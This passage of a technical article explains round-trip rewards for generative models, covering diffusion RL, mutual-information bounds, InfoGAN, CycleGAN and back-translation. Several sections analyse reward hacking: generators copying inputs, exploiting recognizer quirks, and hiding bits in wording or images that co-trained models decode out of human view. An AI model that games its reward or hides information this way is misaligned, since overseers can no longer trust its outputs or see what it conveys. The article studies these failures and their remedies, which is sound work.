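# Inverse-Model and Round-Trip Rewards for Training Generative AI

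## What is a round-trip reward?

A round-trip reward is a training signal that scores a generative model's output by how well a second model can recover the input from it. The model in training, the *generator*, turns an input $x$ into an output $y$, for example a prompt into an image or an English sentence into a French one. The *inverse model*, which is sometimes an ordinary program, then estimates $x$ from $y$. The reward is high if the estimate is close to $x$. An inverse model that takes in images, video or sound is also called a *recognizer*. Researchers have used round-trip rewards to train image, speech, translation, code and chemistry models and, most recently, models that describe another model's internal states in English.

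### One training step, start to finish

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, built an early reward of this type for images. Their generator was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Their recognizer was LLaVA, a *vision-language model* (a language model that accepts images as well as text). One of their prompts was "a dolphin riding a bike". The steps below are theirs, but the captions and scores are invented, and the arithmetic follows a method common in later work.

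The generator produces four images from the prompt, each from different starting noise. LLaVA then receives each image and the question "what is happening in this image?", but not the prompt, and outputs a short description. A separate measure called BERTScore compares the description with the prompt by representing the words of both as vectors. In the version that Black and colleagues used, it computes how well the description matches each word of the prompt, and this score is the reward.

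| Image | LLaVA's description | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a dolphin riding a bicycle on a beach | 0.92 | +0.12 |
| 2 | a bicycle parked beside a pool | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 3 | a dolphin jumping out of the water | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| 4 | a man riding a bike by the sea | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A *reward* is a number that training pushes up, and its negative can always serve as a *loss*, a number that training pushes down. The last column shows the *advantage*, which is how much better an output scored than the other outputs from the same prompt. Scoring within a group is the core of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which usually also divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is about 0.079, so dividing by it gives advantages of roughly +1.5, −1.3, −0.3 and 0.

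Now the generator has to change. Ordinary training would trace how a small change in each weight alters the final score, but a sampled caption breaks that chain. *Reinforcement learning* gets around the break by trial: the generator produces outputs, and training makes the well-scored ones more probable. The *policy gradient* is the formula for doing so,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

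where $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator produces $y$ from $x$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights so that $y$ becomes likelier. The advantage $A$ sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. (For a diffusion model nobody can calculate the probability of a whole image exactly, so Black and colleagues sum the same expression over the noise-removal steps, each of which has a simple Gaussian probability.) After the update, images like the first are more likely and images like the second less likely. The fourth has no effect. LLaVA's weights stay as they were.

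A real run repeats this many times. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, sampled 32 prompts per iteration with eight images each, and trained one generator for about 100 hours on 32 processors. Besides speeding up training, using many prompts can help the generator improve on prompts it always fails. If all the images for a prompt score the same, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that group. Stable Diffusion at first never produced the cycling dolphin, and Black and colleagues think it would probably never have improved if trained on that prompt alone. It improved because of what it learned from other prompts.

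Many training runs add a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the generator for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the generator as it was before this training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It limits how strange the outputs can become as training increases the reward.

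### Why people want such rewards, and where they came from

These rewards are appealing mostly because they save human work. Teaching a generator to follow prompts would otherwise take large numbers of human ratings, and Black and colleagues proposed using LLaVA's descriptions instead. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, used round trips to produce 866,000 comparisons between better and worse captions or images, about as many as the 851,000 in the human-labelled Pick-a-Pic v2. In other fields, the rewards make up for a lack of paired data. Chemists have large databases of molecules with no description or synthesis route attached, and Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, could train on the molecules alone, because each molecule serves as both the input and the correct answer.

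Human knowledge still enters through the inverse model. LLaVA can check for a dolphin only because its makers trained it on images with text. Black and colleagues note that the reward favours images that include the prompt's details only "to the extent that those visual details are legible" to the inverse model.

The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In an *autoencoder*, a design from the 1980s, an encoder network turns an input into an intermediate code and a decoder network rebuilds the input from that code. The loss is the difference between the original and rebuilt input. Translators had long checked their work by *back-translation*, putting the translated text back into the source language. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the machine version to Huang, who in 1990 used round trips as a quality check for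 people who could not read the target language, and then to Sennrich and colleagues, who in 2016 used back-translation to generate training sentences. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN, an image system whose loss includes *cycle consistency*, the requirement that going from $x$ to $y$ and back returns approximately $x$. Black and colleagues later used reinforcement learning with rewards from a fixed recognizer. The newest branch uses an autoencoder with English prose as the intermediate code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe the internal activity of another and a second to rebuild that activity from the description.

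### Measuring, filtering and training

A round-trip check can serve as a reward, but people also use it to evaluate finished models and clean datasets. Much of their confidence in round trips comes from these less demanding uses.

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) uses the round trip to evaluate models. A language model described a stretch of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers replaced the code with a comment containing that description and had the same model write the code again. The score was the share of rewritten versions that passed the unit tests, small programs that check what code does. Across seven models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, this score had a correlation of 0.96 with the usual measure, the share of problems that a model solves from human-written descriptions. Some code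 is easy to guess from its surroundings, so the researchers also had each model rewrite the code from an uninformative comment, and subtracted that score from the round-trip score. The best model, DeepSeekCoder-33B, scored 40.2% on the round trip, and 30.4 points of that depended on the description. The descriptions did not improve the score of the weakest model, PaLM 2-S.

Filtering means keeping only the examples that pass the round trip. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, had one model write a question for a known answer in a passage, had another model answer it, and kept the question if the two answers agreed. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) describes a similar filter for machine-generated instructions, which improved the trained model on every benchmark in the comparison. How much a filter removes depends on its threshold. In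 *MargEmbed-Akan* (2026), a project on question search in Twi, a language of Ghana, the researchers translated 35,629 English questions into Twi and back, and kept a pair if the vectors for the original and returned questions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. Only 134 pairs failed. These were plainly broken, while most subtler mistranslations stayed in.

In both of these uses, the score doesn't affect what the generator produces, so the model produces bad outputs that score well no more often than it did before. Training on the score can make these outputs more common. Suppose one image in a thousand has a quirk that raises the recognizer's score without improving the image. The policy gradient makes the quirk a little more common at each step in which it appears, and after enough steps nearly every image may have it. So a high correlation between round-trip scores and quality in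 finished models, such as the 0.96 above, is weak evidence that the score will work as a training target.

Allamanis and colleagues anticipated that a model could earn a perfect score by ignoring its instructions and reciting the code, since the second step would only have to copy it back. They thought this unlikely in normally trained models but warned that it "can arise naturally" when the score is a training objective. Kong and colleagues encountered the same problem in chemistry, where a generator could earn an exceptionally high reward by copying its input into its output. To counter this, they added a score for correct format. In reaction prediction, for instance, a chemistry program checks that the output is a single product, and the added score has enough weight to cancel the gain from copying.

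Filtering becomes more like training when it is repeated. Black and colleagues tested a loop in which a generator makes images, a threshold removes the poor ones, and the generator trains on the rest. They class this as a reinforcement learning method, and the same pressure is present in it. Bahng and colleagues' method falls between filtering and training. They use scores to rank outputs from 15 existing models, then train a generator on this fixed set of comparisons, so the generator cannot test new outputs against the inverse model as it learns.

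### Design choices

LLaVA was a *frozen* inverse model, meaning that its weights did not change while the generator trained. A *co-trained* inverse model learns together with the generator, as in CycleGAN and in the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. It can adapt to the generator's outputs, but the two models can also develop conventions that no outside reader shares. Even those English descriptions are readable because of the models' initial training and a KL penalty, since the reconstruction objective does not require readability. Kong and colleagues first tried updating two copies of one model, but training was unstable, so they froze the inverse model. In an iterative version, they swap the roles between rounds, so that the improved model becomes the next frozen scorer.

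A few tasks allow an *exact inverse*, which is a fixed program, such as a compiler or a renderer, that recovers or checks $x$ by rule. Training then can't exploit the errors of a learned inverse model, though the rule may not cover the whole task. The code experiment by Allamanis and colleagues is a mixed case, with a language model as the inverse and unit tests for the comparison. In any of these setups, researchers can also keep a separate *held-out* inverse model out of training and use it afterwards to test whether other models can recover $x$ too.

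Another decision is whether the same model should serve as both generator and inverse model. Some recent image generators are *unified* models that both read and produce images, so they can score their own output, as in *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026). In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with outside recognizers. They argue that a model's reading half is well suited to scoring the model's own images because the reading and drawing halves share a vision encoder and training data. But the halves may also share errors. If both mistake storks for herons, the model can draw a stork when asked for a heron and the round trip will still succeed. Liu and colleagues kept the generator and recognizer separate, but matched the recognizer to the prompts by using the same frozen model to score the images and to write the training prompts, which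 were long captions of about 100,000 existing pictures.

The last choice is how to turn recovery into a number. Black and colleagues, like Bahng and colleagues, have the inverse model $g$ write out or draw a full reconstruction and then measure its similarity to the original, $r(x,y) = s(x, g(y))$. Everything then depends on $s$. Kong and colleagues point out that BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, is a poor guide to whether two strings of chemical notation describe similar molecules. Their alternative is to skip the reconstruction and ask how probable the original input is, given the output:

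$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, y).$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the input (words or pieces of words), and $p$ is the probability that the inverse model assigns to each one given $y$ and the tokens before it. One pass through the model gives the whole sum, and since the model samples nothing, the same image always gets the same reward. Liu et al. and Huang et al. both use this form for images. In a small check on four pairs of pictures, Huang et al. scored images of two cats and of five cats against a prompt for two. With five cats, the probability fell mainly at the word "Two", which lowered the average.

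Some prompts are easier to predict than others whatever the image shows, which seems to make likelihood a flawed reward. Subtracting $\log p(x)$, the prompt's score with no image, would correct for this. Huang and colleagues show that group-relative training makes the correction unnecessary. The correction is the same for every image from one prompt, so it shifts each reward and the group mean equally and cancels out of the advantage. The rewards can be used to compare images only within a prompt, so a reward of −1.2 on one prompt and −2.0 on another does not show which image is the better match.

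## What does a round-trip reward measure, and what can it not tell apart?

The average likelihood reward over many inputs is, up to a constant, a lower bound on how much information the outputs carry about the inputs. It doesn't measure correctness, because a wrong output can carry a lot of information about its input and a correct one may carry very little.

### The Barber–Agakov bound

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone observes it:

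$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Eight equally likely articles have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one out. The *conditional entropy* $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the input that remains after seeing the output. The *mutual information* is the difference between them,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y).$$

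It equals $H(X)$ if the output always reveals the input, and zero if the output has nothing to do with it.

Computing this directly requires the true posterior $p(x\mid y)$, the probability that $x$ was the input given that this generator produced $y$. That depends on what the generator does with every possible input, which nobody can calculate for images or text. An inverse model supplies an approximation, $q(x\mid y)$. In 2003 Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, showed that any such approximation gives a lower bound. The derivation begins by writing out the conditional entropy:

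$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x\mid y)\right],$$

where the average runs over inputs and the outputs that the generator makes from them. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x\mid y)$ inside the logarithm splits the last term in two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(x\mid y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x\mid y)}{q(x\mid y)}\right].$$

For any one output $y$, the final term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true posterior and the inverse model's guess. It is never negative. With natural logarithms, $\log t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, so

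$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_x p(x\mid y)\log\frac{q(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid y)} \le \sum_x p(x\mid y)\left(\frac{q(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid y)} - 1\right) \le 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Dropping the term therefore leaves the Barber–Agakov bound:

$$I(X;Y) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(x\mid y)\right].$$

The version with the gap left in, which Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, also give, is more useful here. Rearranged, it splits the average reward into its parts:

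$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(x\mid y)\right]}_{\text{average reward}} = I(X;Y) - H(X) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid y)\,\|\,q(x\mid y)\big)\right].$$

The choice of training inputs fixes $H(X)$, so the generator can raise its reward by putting more information about the input into its outputs, or by producing outputs that the inverse model interprets more accurately. A co-trained inverse model can also close the gap by adapting to the generator's outputs. Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates the two updates, improving the encoder with the decoder fixed and then the decoder with the encoder fixed.

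We can estimate the average from samples alone, by running the generator and looking up the inverse model's probability for the true input. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) used the bound for this reason in settings where the environment's probabilities are unknown. The image rewards that divide by the number of tokens in the prompt give long prompts less weight in the average, but the division doesn't change how they rank the outputs for any one prompt.

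Many rewards that compare a reconstruction with the original fit the same formula. Squared error is, up to constants, the negative log-probability of the original under a Gaussian of fixed width centred on the reconstruction. Barber and Agakov treat the ordinary autoencoder as a special case of their method for this reason. Absolute error corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak.

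A round-trip reward measures how much information about the input a particular inverse model can get out of the output. The formula has no term for whether the output is correct. Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the outputs, so a French translation and the same translation in cipher carry equal information about the English sentence. Whether the reward is related to correctness depends on the inverse model and the task.

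### InfoGAN: full marks for an arbitrary code

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) gave the generator the usual random noise and a code drawn uniformly from ten values. An ordinary GAN's objective doesn't require the generator to use the code, so they trained a recognizer alongside the generator to recover the code from the image, and added the Barber–Agakov bound to the generator's objective.

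On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the bound quickly reached its maximum, which is the entropy of the code, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats (3.32 bits). A GAN trained without the extra term put little information about the code into its images. In InfoGAN, changing the code usually changed which digit appeared, even though the model was trained without labels.

InfoGAN's objective did not determine which code went with which digit. Chen and colleagues matched codes to digits after training, and the recognizer then classified handwritten digits with a 5% error rate. Ten codes can be assigned to ten digits in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways, all with the same reward. The ambiguity does no harm in InfoGAN because the codes have no meaning before training, but prompts already have meanings.

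### Wrong but invertible

Suppose a generator receives one of four equally likely prompts and always draws the wrong thing, in a consistent way. A co-trained recognizer has learned which picture this generator draws for each prompt. A frozen recognizer uses the ordinary meanings of the words, and gives probability 0.97 to the word for whatever is in the picture and 0.01 to each of the other three.

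| Prompt | Picture | Co-trained recognizer's probability for the prompt | Frozen recognizer's probability for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | a dog | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| dog | a car | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| car | a bus | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| bus | a cat | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The co-trained recognizer gives an average reward of $\log_2 1 = 0$, the highest possible. The frozen one gives $\log_2 0.01 \approx -6.64$, but would give $\log_2 0.97 \approx -0.04$ to a generator that drew the right things. In either case, the pictures carry 2 bits about the prompt, which is all the information the prompt contains. The 6.64-bit penalty comes entirely from the KL term, which measures the mismatch between the actual distribution of prompts given a picture from this generator and the distribution the frozen recognizer predicts.

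Four prompts can be matched one-to-one with four kinds of output in 24 ways, only one of which is correct. If the recognizer is trained along with the generator, all 24 can get a perfect score. When both models start from random weights, the reward does not favour the correct assignment over the others. When both start from pretrained weights, they begin close to the prompts' ordinary meanings and may well stay there, but because of the starting weights rather than the reward. With a frozen recognizer, the reward favours the correct assignment, except where the recognizer shares the generator's mistakes.

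### Correct but lossy

Suppose the task is to state who won, given one of eight equally likely football reports, four of home wins and four of away wins. The two correct summaries, "The home team won" and "The away team won", each fit four reports.

A correct summary carries 1 bit of information, which cuts the uncertainty about the report from 3 bits to 2. The best possible inverse model gives probability 1/4 to each of the four matching reports, so the average reward is $\log_2 \tfrac14 = -2$. No improvement in the inverse model can raise this reward, because the summary doesn't contain the remaining 2 bits.

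The generator can encode the missing information in the summary's wording and punctuation. It could write "won" or "has won" and end the sentence with or without a full stop, which makes four versions of each summary, one for each report. The summaries then carry all 3 bits, and a co-trained inverse model that learns the convention gives a reward of 0. The summaries look the same as before to a human reader. Jointly trained models develop hidden codes like this in practice. Adding visible detail, such as the score and the goalscorers' names, would also raise the reward, so the reward partly just favours longer summaries.

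The summaries don't have to be true to score well. A generator that names the wrong winner every time, but uses a different version of the sentence for each report, also scores 0, which is higher than the score for plain, correct summaries. Scoring within a group does not fix this. If three summaries of a report are plain and get −2, and a fourth contains the code and gets 0, the group mean is −1.5. The coded summary then has an advantage of +1.5, so training makes it more probable.

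A frozen inverse model that ignored punctuation and tense would remove the incentive to write coded summaries. These summaries would still carry 3 bits, but the KL gap would grow from 0 to 2 bits, leaving the reward at −2. A real neural network is unlikely to ignore every such feature, and training tends to find the ones that affect the network's output.

Another option is to limit the output. If the generator may write only the two plain sentences, each output can carry at most 1 bit, which leaves no room for the code. But there are 70 ways to give one sentence to four of the reports and the other to the rest. All 70 earn −2 from an inverse model trained alongside the generator, and only one of them makes every summary true. A better remedy is to have the inverse model recover who won instead of which report the summary came from. A plain correct summary then earns the full reward, and extra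 bits add nothing to it. However, somebody has to decide in advance which facts a summary should preserve.

### Why CycleGAN has many perfect solutions

CycleGAN adds a requirement that might seem to rule out the wrong assignments. It learns from two unpaired collections, such as photographs and paintings, using a generator $G$ from the first to the second and a generator $F$ back. Discriminators push the outputs of each to look, as a collection, like the real items on that side. Its loss is

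$$\mathcal{L}(G,F) = D(G(x), Y) + D(F(y), X) + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)) - x\| + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|\right),$$

where $D$ is zero if the two distributions match and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the round trips.

Matching distributions helps with the four prompts if their frequencies differ. Suppose cats make up 40% of both the prompts and the real pictures, and dogs make up 30%. A generator that drew a dog for every cat prompt would produce too many dogs, and the discriminator could detect this. The generator could only swap items of equal frequency without being detected.

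Real images, however, vary continuously, which leaves much more room for mappings that the reward cannot tell apart. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) analyses the problem using the symmetries of a distribution. A symmetry is an invertible rule that moves individual items but leaves the distribution as a whole unchanged, such as reflecting a bell curve about its mean. Any lopsided distribution on a continuous scale has symmetries too. For example, one can swap the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on.

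They proved that every symmetry of the data turns one exact solution into another. If $G$ and $F$ have zero loss and $\varphi$ is a symmetry of the first collection, then the pair $G\circ\varphi$ and $\varphi^{-1}\circ F$ (apply $\varphi$ before $G$, and undo it after $F$) also has zero loss. Since $\varphi$ leaves the collection unchanged, $G$ receives the same mix of inputs as before and produces the same mix of outputs, so the discriminators detect no difference. On the way back, $F$ recovers $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi^{-1}$ turns it into $x$, so the round trip is also perfect. They also proved the converse, that any two exact solutions differ by exactly one symmetry, so there are as many exact solutions as the data has symmetries.

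This matters because symmetries are nearly universal. In *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) showed that a continuous symmetry other than the identity exists whenever the data has a continuous density that is positive everywhere on a connected region without holes.

Networks can learn the unwanted solutions. Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate MNIST digits into MNIST digits, so the natural solution was to return each image unchanged. When they labeled the outputs with a separate classifier, they found that the system had learned something close to a fixed permutation of the digits, in which, for instance, 2 became 6 and 6 became 2. Their generators had no skip connections, which make copying easy by carrying image detail directly from a network's early layers to its late ones. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that network design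 is a large part of why such failures are not more common, since the loss does not prevent them.

In a second experiment, they translated between two types of brain scan and tested whether the loss could detect a left-right flip. When they flipped the outputs of a trained system, the loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01. Yet the flipped scans were much further from the true ones. In one direction of translation, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy, higher being better) fell from 23.8 to 15.4. The trained network had not learned to flip scans by itself, so the experiment shows only a weakness in the loss.

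CycleGAN's usual safeguard is an *identity loss*, which penalizes a generator for changing an image. With this loss at a weight of 10, flipping raised the total from 0.46 to 2.31, so the symmetry was much weaker. But the accuracy of the unflipped scans improved only slightly, from 23.8 to 24.6, and higher weights did no better. The safeguard is most needed when the two collections look very different, but it is also weakest then, because the correct translation changes every image a lot and incurs a large identity penalty too. Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN between very different types of image in critical work such as medicine.

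### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

A task is *identifiable* if only the correct mapping reaches the best possible score. CycleGAN's task is not identifiable without further assumptions, so later work has looked for assumptions that would make it identifiable. One approach is to restrict the mapping. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) notes that an invertible mapping need not preserve the meaning of any particular item, and recasts the task as optimal transport, which seeks the mapping that moves items the least in total. This works if the correct mapping is the one that moves items the least, which is doubtful when the task is, say, to rotate an image.

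Shrestha and Fu use labels instead. Their method, DIMENSION, keeps the usual round-trip consistency requirement and also requires the translated images to match the target collection within each of several labelled groups, such as faces with black hair. It doesn't need images paired with their translations. The labels help because a symmetry must preserve every group at once to go undetected. For example, two bell curves with different means are each symmetric about their own mean, so no single reflection preserves both.

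Their theorem guarantees a unique answer if the groups are *sufficiently diverse*, meaning that for any two separate regions of the data, at least one group assigns them different probabilities. A symmetry that moved one region onto the other would then change that group's distribution, and the group's discriminator could detect it. If each pair of groups fails the condition with probability at most $\rho$, $n$ groups give the correct mapping with probability at least $1-\rho^{n(n-1)/2}$, which rises quickly with $n$. For $\rho = 0.5$ and four groups, this bound is 98.4%. A second theorem covers partial failure, where the error grows in proportion to the size of the largest region that the groups do not distinguish.

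One test of this translated MNIST digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees. The outputs were compared with the correct images using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (lower is better). DIMENSION scored 0.11, while CycleGAN scored 0.34 with its basic loss and 0.27 with the identity loss. This test slightly favors DIMENSION because the labels were the digits themselves, and matching each digit separately directly forbids turning a 2 into a 6. Turning outlines into rotated photographs of shoes is stronger evidence, because the labels gave only the type of shoe. DIMENSION scored 0.29 on that task, against 0.43 for CycleGAN with the basic loss and 0.65 with the identity loss.

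Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, show that the mismatches seen in GANs also occur in *flow matching*, a newer method that learns a velocity field to carry one distribution gradually into another. They extend the labelled-group guarantee to flow matching.

The result that needs the least supervision so far uses one correct pair instead of the labels. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) assume that the correct mapping has a sparse *Jacobian*, the table of how strongly each output coordinate responds to each input coordinate. Roughly, each input pixel must affect only a few output pixels, in a pattern that distinguishes it from every other. Their method looks for the sparsest invertible mapping that matches the distributions and gets the known pair right.

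The proof rules out wrong mappings in stages. Sparsity leaves only mappings that shuffle the coordinates and rescale each one separately. Matching the distributions then leaves a finite number of rescalings, such as swapping high percentiles with low ones. Any wrong mapping that remains does not match the known pair, because a percentile swap leaves only the median in place and a randomly chosen pair will almost never fall exactly there.

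In a two-dimensional toy problem, adding one pair cut the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. On rotated digits, the error was 0.20 with one pair, 0.35 for DIMENSION and 0.60 for CycleGAN. A rotation is close to an ideal case because each output pixel depends on one input pixel. For the rotated shoes, Shrestha and colleagues needed ten pairs and scored 0.32, slightly worse than DIMENSION. They attribute the extra pairs to mappings that are only approximately sparse and to imperfect optimization. The theorem also assumes exact pairs and unlimited data.

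All these guarantees assume that each input has exactly one correct output and each output matches exactly one input. The football summaries break this assumption because four reports share a summary. Generating a picture from a prompt also breaks it because many pictures are correct.

### When a high score does imply a correct output

Having several correct answers is not a problem for a round-trip reward if the inverse direction is well defined and fixed independently. Jia and Gao (2025), in *A Cycle-Consistency Constrained Framework for Dynamic Solution Space Reduction in Noninjective Regression*, trained one network on known examples to compute functions such as the frequency of a spring from its stiffness and mass. They trained a second network to propose a stiffness and mass for a required frequency, scoring it only by what the first network computed from its proposal. Many combinations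 give the same frequency, and the round trip accepts any of them. A proposal is correct here if it gives the required frequency, so the only danger is an error in the first network.

For the general case, the likelihood reward allows a simple calculation. Let the average reward be $-\varepsilon$ bits. Whenever the inverse model gives the true input a probability of one half or less, the reward for that output is −1 or lower, so this can happen for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of outputs that are wrong even though the inverse model gives the true input more than one half. Every wrong output falls into one group or the other, so

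$$P(\text{output is wrong}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

For the generator that drew the right animals and vehicles for a frozen recognizer, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.04 and $\delta$ is zero, so at most about 4% of its pictures are wrong. For the generator that drew the wrong ones for a co-trained recognizer, $\varepsilon$ is zero but $\delta$ is 1.

A small $\varepsilon$ is possible only if the output nearly determines the input, because $\varepsilon$ can't be less than $H(X\mid Y)$. The plain football summaries have $\varepsilon = 2$, so the bound is uninformative for them unless the target is the winner instead of the whole report. Long captions have a similar problem, since a picture doesn't determine the exact wording of its caption. A loss of 0.05 bits per token adds up to 5 bits over 100 tokens. For such inputs the reward may still rank outputs usefully, even though its value gives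 no guarantee.

For $\delta$ to be small, the inverse model must meet three conditions. Its interpretation of outputs must come from a source other than the generator's own habits, such as a fixed program or earlier training on human-labelled data or known pairs. The input it recovers must include everything that makes an output correct. The inverse model must also be accurate on the trained generator's outputs, which may be unlike any it was tested on. An exact inverse makes $\delta$ zero for whatever property its rule checks. With a learned inverse model, the reward can't be used to estimate $\delta$, so estimating it requires judging a sample of the trained generator's outputs in another way.

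## How did round trips teach models to translate without paired examples?

Models learned to translate without paired examples by training on round trips together with another signal of what a good output looks like. They needed the second signal because the easiest way to keep an input recoverable is to leave it unchanged. In CycleGAN, this signal came from discriminators. In text systems, it came from language models and from a rough first translator, built from a dictionary, a limited set of paired sentences or, more recently, a large multilingual model.

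### CycleGAN's four networks

Zhu and colleagues wanted to turn photographs into Monet paintings and horses into zebras, tasks for which nobody has matching pairs of images. CycleGAN's two generators, $G$ from collection $X$ to collection $Y$ and $F$ back, train together with two discriminators. $D_Y$ estimates the probability that an image really comes from $Y$, and $D_X$ does the same for $X$. The adversarial loss for $G$ and $D_Y$ is

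$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\log D_Y(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\left(1 - D_Y(G(x))\right)\right].$$

Training changes $D_Y$ to raise this quantity and $G$ to lower it. The full loss adds the matching term for $F$ and $D_X$ and the two round-trip errors, each a sum of absolute pixel differences multiplied by 10. Minimizing the round-trip errors needs no reinforcement learning because an image is a grid of continuous numbers, so training can trace how a change in $G$'s weights alters the final reconstruction.

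Zhu and colleagues added the round trips because a discriminator receives each output without its input. A large enough generator could match the inputs to the other collection's images in any shuffled order without the discriminator detecting it. In practice, generators trained only against a discriminator often collapsed and produced the same output for every input. The round-trip penalty rules out that collapse, since nothing can recover different inputs from identical outputs. It doesn't rule out a shuffle that $F$ learns to undo, so the non-uniqueness problem remains.

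They measured how much each term contributed on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel with a class such as road, car or building. They ignored the pairing between photographs and labels during training but used it for testing. To test the generated photographs, they ran an existing segmentation network on each one and compared its labels with the input labels, so the test was a round trip with a held-out inverse model. The table gives the share of pixels with the right label and, after the slash, the average overlap between predicted and true regions for each class.

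| Training loss | Labels to photo | Photo to labels |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips only | 0.22 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.02 |
| Discriminators only | 0.51 / 0.08 | 0.53 / 0.07 |
| Discriminators, round trip from $X$ only | 0.55 / 0.12 | 0.49 / 0.07 |
| Discriminators, round trip from $Y$ only | 0.39 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Full CycleGAN | 0.52 / 0.11 | 0.58 / 0.16 |
| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.32 |

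The discriminators account for most of the pixel accuracy, but pixel accuracy is misleading here. Without round trips, the photo-to-labels generator produced the same label map for every photograph and still got 53% of pixels right, presumably because street scenes have similar layouts. Adding both round trips more than doubled the overlap score, which is harder to raise by repeating one label map.

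Human judges shown a real image and a generated one mistook CycleGAN's aerial photographs and maps for the real ones about a quarter of the time. No other unpaired method in the comparison exceeded 2.6%. CycleGAN changed colour and texture well but shape poorly, and when trained to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered the picture. It also failed on a photograph of a man riding a horse, because its training photographs of wild horses contained no riders. When converting photographs to labels, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. The return generator can reverse this swap, so the round-trip loss doesn't penalize it. When CycleGAN reconstructed aerial photographs from maps, the results were often close to the originals, even though a map shows much less detail. Later work traced this to detail hidden in the generated maps.

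### Back-translation as a source of training pairs

Back-translation first became important in machine translation as a way to make training data. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million paired English and German sentences and 160 million German sentences with no translation. To improve English-to-German translation, they first trained a German-to-English system on the pairs. They used it to translate 3.6 million of the unpaired German sentences into English, then added the new pairs to the training data. These pairs matched machine-translated English with German written by people, so the final system learned to produce real German from slightly faulty English.

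This method trains the system without scoring any translations. The back-translator's mistakes add noise to the input but don't change the sentence the system learns to write, so a mediocre back-translator is good enough. On a test set of news articles, the extra data raised the English-to-German score from 23.6 to 26.5 BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100. When Sennrich and colleagues used a cruder search procedure that cut the back-translator's score from 25.0 to 22.3, the final system still reached 26.0. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) later extended the method to hundreds of millions of sentences.

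### Dual learning: back-translation as a reward

Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, turned the return trip into a reward. They used an English-to-French translator, a French-to-English translator and a frozen language model for each language. One pass from an English sentence $x$ works as follows:

1. The English-to-French translator proposes two French sentences.
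2. The French language model computes how probable each one is as a piece of French, whatever it means.
3. The French-to-English translator computes how probable the original sentence is, given each French sentence.
4. A weighted sum of the two log-probabilities gives the reward for each French sentence $y$:

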